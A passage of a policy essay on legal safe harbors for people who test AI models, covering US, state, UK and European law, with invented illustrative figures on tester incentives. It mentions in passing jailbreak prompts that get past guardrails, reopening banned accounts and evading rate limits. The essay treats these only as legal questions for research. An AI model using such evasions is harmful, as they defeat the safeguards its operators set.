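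CyberScoop also describes Anthropic's own disclosure policy, in which the company accepts that researchers have a right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing. The policy defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and testers should do no more than they need to prove that it exists. This rule is sensible for a server vulnerability, where one successful entry is enough proof and a second could do damage, but it fits AI research badly. Someone who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous medical advice may need thousands of answers, and the result is a failure rate rather than a single vulnerability.

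### Protection under US law

A company can break its promises to researchers, and those promises don't bind prosecutors. The US Justice Department partly addressed the second problem in 2022, when it announced a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety.

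Many AI tests don't look for security flaws. Finding that a hiring chatbot favors men is important, for example, but nobody could use that finding to break into anything. HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy's wording had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

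The policy also doesn't stop companies from threatening researchers, because it only instructs federal prosecutors. It may, however, make a threat to call the FBI less frightening.

IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported in October that the office had refused the Section 1201 exemption. The refusal was less of a setback for AI testers than it seemed, because the office reasoned in part that testers using common methods didn't need an exemption. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra explain in an analysis for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy that the office didn't consider three of these methods to be circumvention: using prompts to get past a model's guardrails, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests.

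Geiger's group, the Hacking Policy Council, had asked for this clarification, so it has an interest in presenting the result as a success, but Geiger and Chopra acknowledge its limits. A tester threatened under Section 1201 over a jailbreak prompt now has a good answer, but no exemption. Breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security probably remains illegal, and a company could still sue under the anti-hacking law or for breach of contract.

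The office's reading of the law protects people whether or not they report what they find. Southen could rely on it for the accounts he opened after his first ban, but so could someone who opened new accounts to keep exploiting a fault. Suppose a change like this lowers the sanction in the earlier worked model from 15 to 10 for everyone. Open testing is then worth 1 to both types of tester, so the academics, who had stopped, start testing openly again. The privately motivated testers stay hidden because hiding is worth 3 to them. A safe harbor that depends on reporting gives those testers a reason to come forward, whereas general relief from liability makes hiding safer too.

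The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives the timetable for the next review of exemptions, which is under way. In a notice on 28 October 2026, the office said it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption, including the one for good-faith security research, except one for repairing medical devices, which opponents had challenged. It sorted the remaining proposals into ten classes and will take comments on them until 22 March 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, so anyone who fails to get an exemption in this round can expect to wait another three years.

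State legislatures have paid more attention to AI developers than to the people who test their models. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by disclose.io, reviewed ten bills on advanced AI in seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large developers to take steps such as publishing safety plans, reducing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. None of the bills punishes researchers or gives them a safe harbor.

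Disclose.io thinks these laws could still make research harder. Most of the bills count a cyberattack as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures dozens of people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than an authorized test would cause. But a developer that has to plan for such an attack will consider what its model could help someone do, which gives it another reason to refuse requests that look like hacking. Disclose.io calls this an inference and notes that developers refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

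Connecticut's law comes closest to dealing with the problem. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system. A test the system's owner has approved therefore isn't a cyberattack, and the developer doesn't have to plan against it. But the developer may still treat the test as misuse and close the tester's account, which Disclose.io would want a real safe harbor to forbid.

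### Protection in Europe

The Computer Misuse Act 1990, Britain's main hacking law, has no general defense for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister promised one for researchers who meet "certain safeguards". The government announced its plans in May 2026, and The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes the safeguards, citing people briefed on the plans.

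The defense would cover researchers only when they scan internet-connected systems. They would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before they could confirm it was real or judge how serious it was. They would also have to be British nationals and hold an accreditation that only about 300 people have, or 0.4 percent of the country's cybersecurity workforce. They would have to do the test themselves, and the proposals didn't address whether an AI agent working for an accredited researcher would qualify.

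Almost none of the testers in this debate would benefit from the defense. Typing a jailbreak prompt into a chatbot isn't scanning, and hobbyists, students and most academics don't have the required accreditation. Even an accredited researcher could report only a suspicion to the owner, and owners usually want proof before they act. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that rules tied to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The government reportedly worries that a broader defense would give criminals legal cover.

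The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* reports that the government expects to include the reform in a forthcoming National Security Bill. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) describes another part of the package, civil orders that could limit what a suspected hacker may do before there is enough evidence to prosecute. Breaking an order could lead to prison. A senior police officer expected the orders in late 2027 or early 2028. They are meant for dangerous offenders, but the research defense is so narrow that an unaccredited tester could have reason to fear them too.

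Some other European countries protect a wider range of people. Since 2013, Dutch prosecutors have had a policy of considering whether a hacker acted in the public interest, went no further than necessary and could have used a less intrusive method. A 2023 Belgian law allows researchers to look for vulnerabilities without the owner's consent if they mean no harm, do only what is necessary and promptly tell both the owner and the national cybersecurity center. They need the center's agreement before they publish. Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. It excludes phishing and attacks that overload a system, and researchers may not seek any financial benefit beyond their normal pay.

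The Belgian and Portuguese laws protect researchers from prosecution, which a company can't do. Researchers get this protection only if they tell the authorities. But under the Belgian rule on publication, the government and the system's owner can know about a test while the public doesn't. All three countries had conventional computer systems in mind. A tester who uses an ordinary account to get a chatbot to produce something offensive may not have committed the offense that these laws excuse, and could still lose the account.

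The European Union took a different approach in its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which requires each member state to name a coordinator for vulnerability reports and let people report to it anonymously if they ask. The system's owner can then learn about a flaw without learning who found it. This reporting is only partly open, but for users it may be nearly as good as a signed report, because the owner can fix the flaw either way.

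### Evidence that protection changes behavior

The Record reports that, according to security industry trade bodies, some British firms already send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. If so, legal protection affects where people work, and Britain's law moves some research abroad without ending it. Firms with foreign offices can move their research more easily than individuals can.

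The industry also says that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. This is some evidence against the fear that a legal defense for researchers would protect criminals. But the industry is campaigning for that defense, and its evidence is only that governments haven't reported a problem. A better test would be to compare how often defendants claimed to be researchers, and how often the claim succeeded, before and after a country changed its law.

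Neither claim shows that protection increases reporting. Counting reports before and after a company adopts a safe harbor can't show it either, because companies often introduce a safe harbor together with a bounty and an announcement, and any of the three could bring in more reports. The invented figures below show how comparing similar companies would separate these effects.

| What the company introduced | Reports in the year before | Reports in the year after |
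|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 120 |
| Safe harbor | 100 | 135 |
| Bounty | 100 | 170 |
| Safe harbor and bounty | 100 | 190 |

If a company introduced both a bounty and a safe harbor, it would see 90 more reports. The safe harbor would account for only 20 of them, though the company might credit it with the whole increase. Another 20 would have come anyway, since reports also rose at the company that did nothing, and the bounty alone accounts for the other 50. Without a bounty, the safe harbor adds 15 reports. It adds more with one, perhaps because people trust an offer of money more if the company has promised not to sue them.

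Some of the necessary data is easy to collect. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) used HackerOne's public interface to retrieve the records of 590 programs, including whether each paid bounties and whether it had a safe harbor. A researcher could repeat this every month and compare programs that add a safe harbor with those that don't. HackerOne would have to supply the number of reports and, ideally, the number of people who sent them, because one tester with an automated tool can file 50 reports, which would make the safe harbor look effective even if nobody else had come forward.

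Such a study could still mislead, because companies that adopt a safe harbor early may already have been friendly to researchers, and their reports might have risen without it. HackerOne could address this by inviting a randomly chosen half of its programs to adopt the AI version first. Comparing all the invited programs, including those that declined, with all the others would then measure the effect of the invitation. Waiting several months before counting reports would also help distinguish a lasting change from a brief rise caused by publicity at the launch.

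A rise in the number of named reporters is also ambiguous, because testers who were hiding may have come forward or people who had given up testing may have started again. Asking reporters on the form whether they had found faults in the past year without reporting them would help distinguish the two. Some people wouldn't answer honestly, but a safe harbor that covered past research would give them less reason to lie.

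### Would the same people have reported anyway?

A skeptic could accept everything above and still think that safe harbors achieve little. Researchers careful enough to read and follow a disclosure policy tend to report faults anyway, and people who sell or use faults won't accept a duty to report them.

The NTIA survey gives this objection some support. In it, 92 percent of researchers already typically coordinated disclosure, so a safe harbor could have raised that share by at most 8 percentage points.

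But that figure covers only flaws that people had already found. Fear of legal action had stopped or changed a project for about a quarter of Gamero-Garrido and colleagues' respondents, so a safe harbor may do more to get tests started than to get finished ones reported. A company that looked only at its existing testers would miss that benefit, because the additional reports would come from people it had never heard from.

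How much people trust the promise also affects who responds. In the worked model with a sanction of 15, suppose that the company offers a full safe harbor to open testers, and that they think it will keep its word with probability q. Their expected loss falls from 7.5 to 7.5(1 − q), and open testing is worth:

6 − 7.5(1 − q)

The academics would otherwise stop testing and get 0, so they test openly if q is above 0.2. The privately motivated testers can get 2.5 by hiding, so they test openly only if q is above about 0.53. If everyone puts q at 0.4, all 70 academics return and all 30 privately motivated testers stay hidden. The academics' return lowers the hidden share of testing from 100 to 30 percent, although none of the hidden testers has switched to testing openly.

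In this example, the safe harbor brings back people who had stopped, so the skeptic is wrong that it only helps those who would have reported anyway. The skeptic is right that it doesn't reach hidden testers. To reach them, the company would have to make its promise more believable, for instance by giving up the sole right to judge good faith or by publishing how many suspended researchers got their accounts back. A bounty would also help, since a privately motivated tester who likes money would gain more from reporting.

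The duties make coming forward less appealing. Suppose that reporting promptly, waiting 90 days and staying within scope lower a tester's payoff from open testing by 4. The payoff is then only 2, even for testers who trust the company completely. Academics would still test openly, but privately motivated testers would not, because they get 2.5 from hiding. A company that adds conditions to keep out bad actors can therefore attract only the testers it was least worried about.

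A company also loses little by promising not to sue people who would have reported anyway. The promise involves no payment, and the company would never have sued these people. They still benefit, because they no longer need to consult a lawyer before they report. A bounty, by contrast, has to be paid to everyone who reports. If a company pays $1,000 for each report and gets 110 instead of 100, it spends $110,000 for ten additional reports, or $11,000 each.

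The technical safe harbor costs more because someone has to review the appeals, including some from criminals. Suppose 1,000 suspended users appeal each year, 50 of them are genuine researchers, and each review costs $100. The company would spend $100,000 to restore 50 accounts, or $2,000 per researcher. Asking for a research plan or a reference before the review would reduce false appeals, but it would also favor people affiliated with a university over independent testers, who have more reason to hide.
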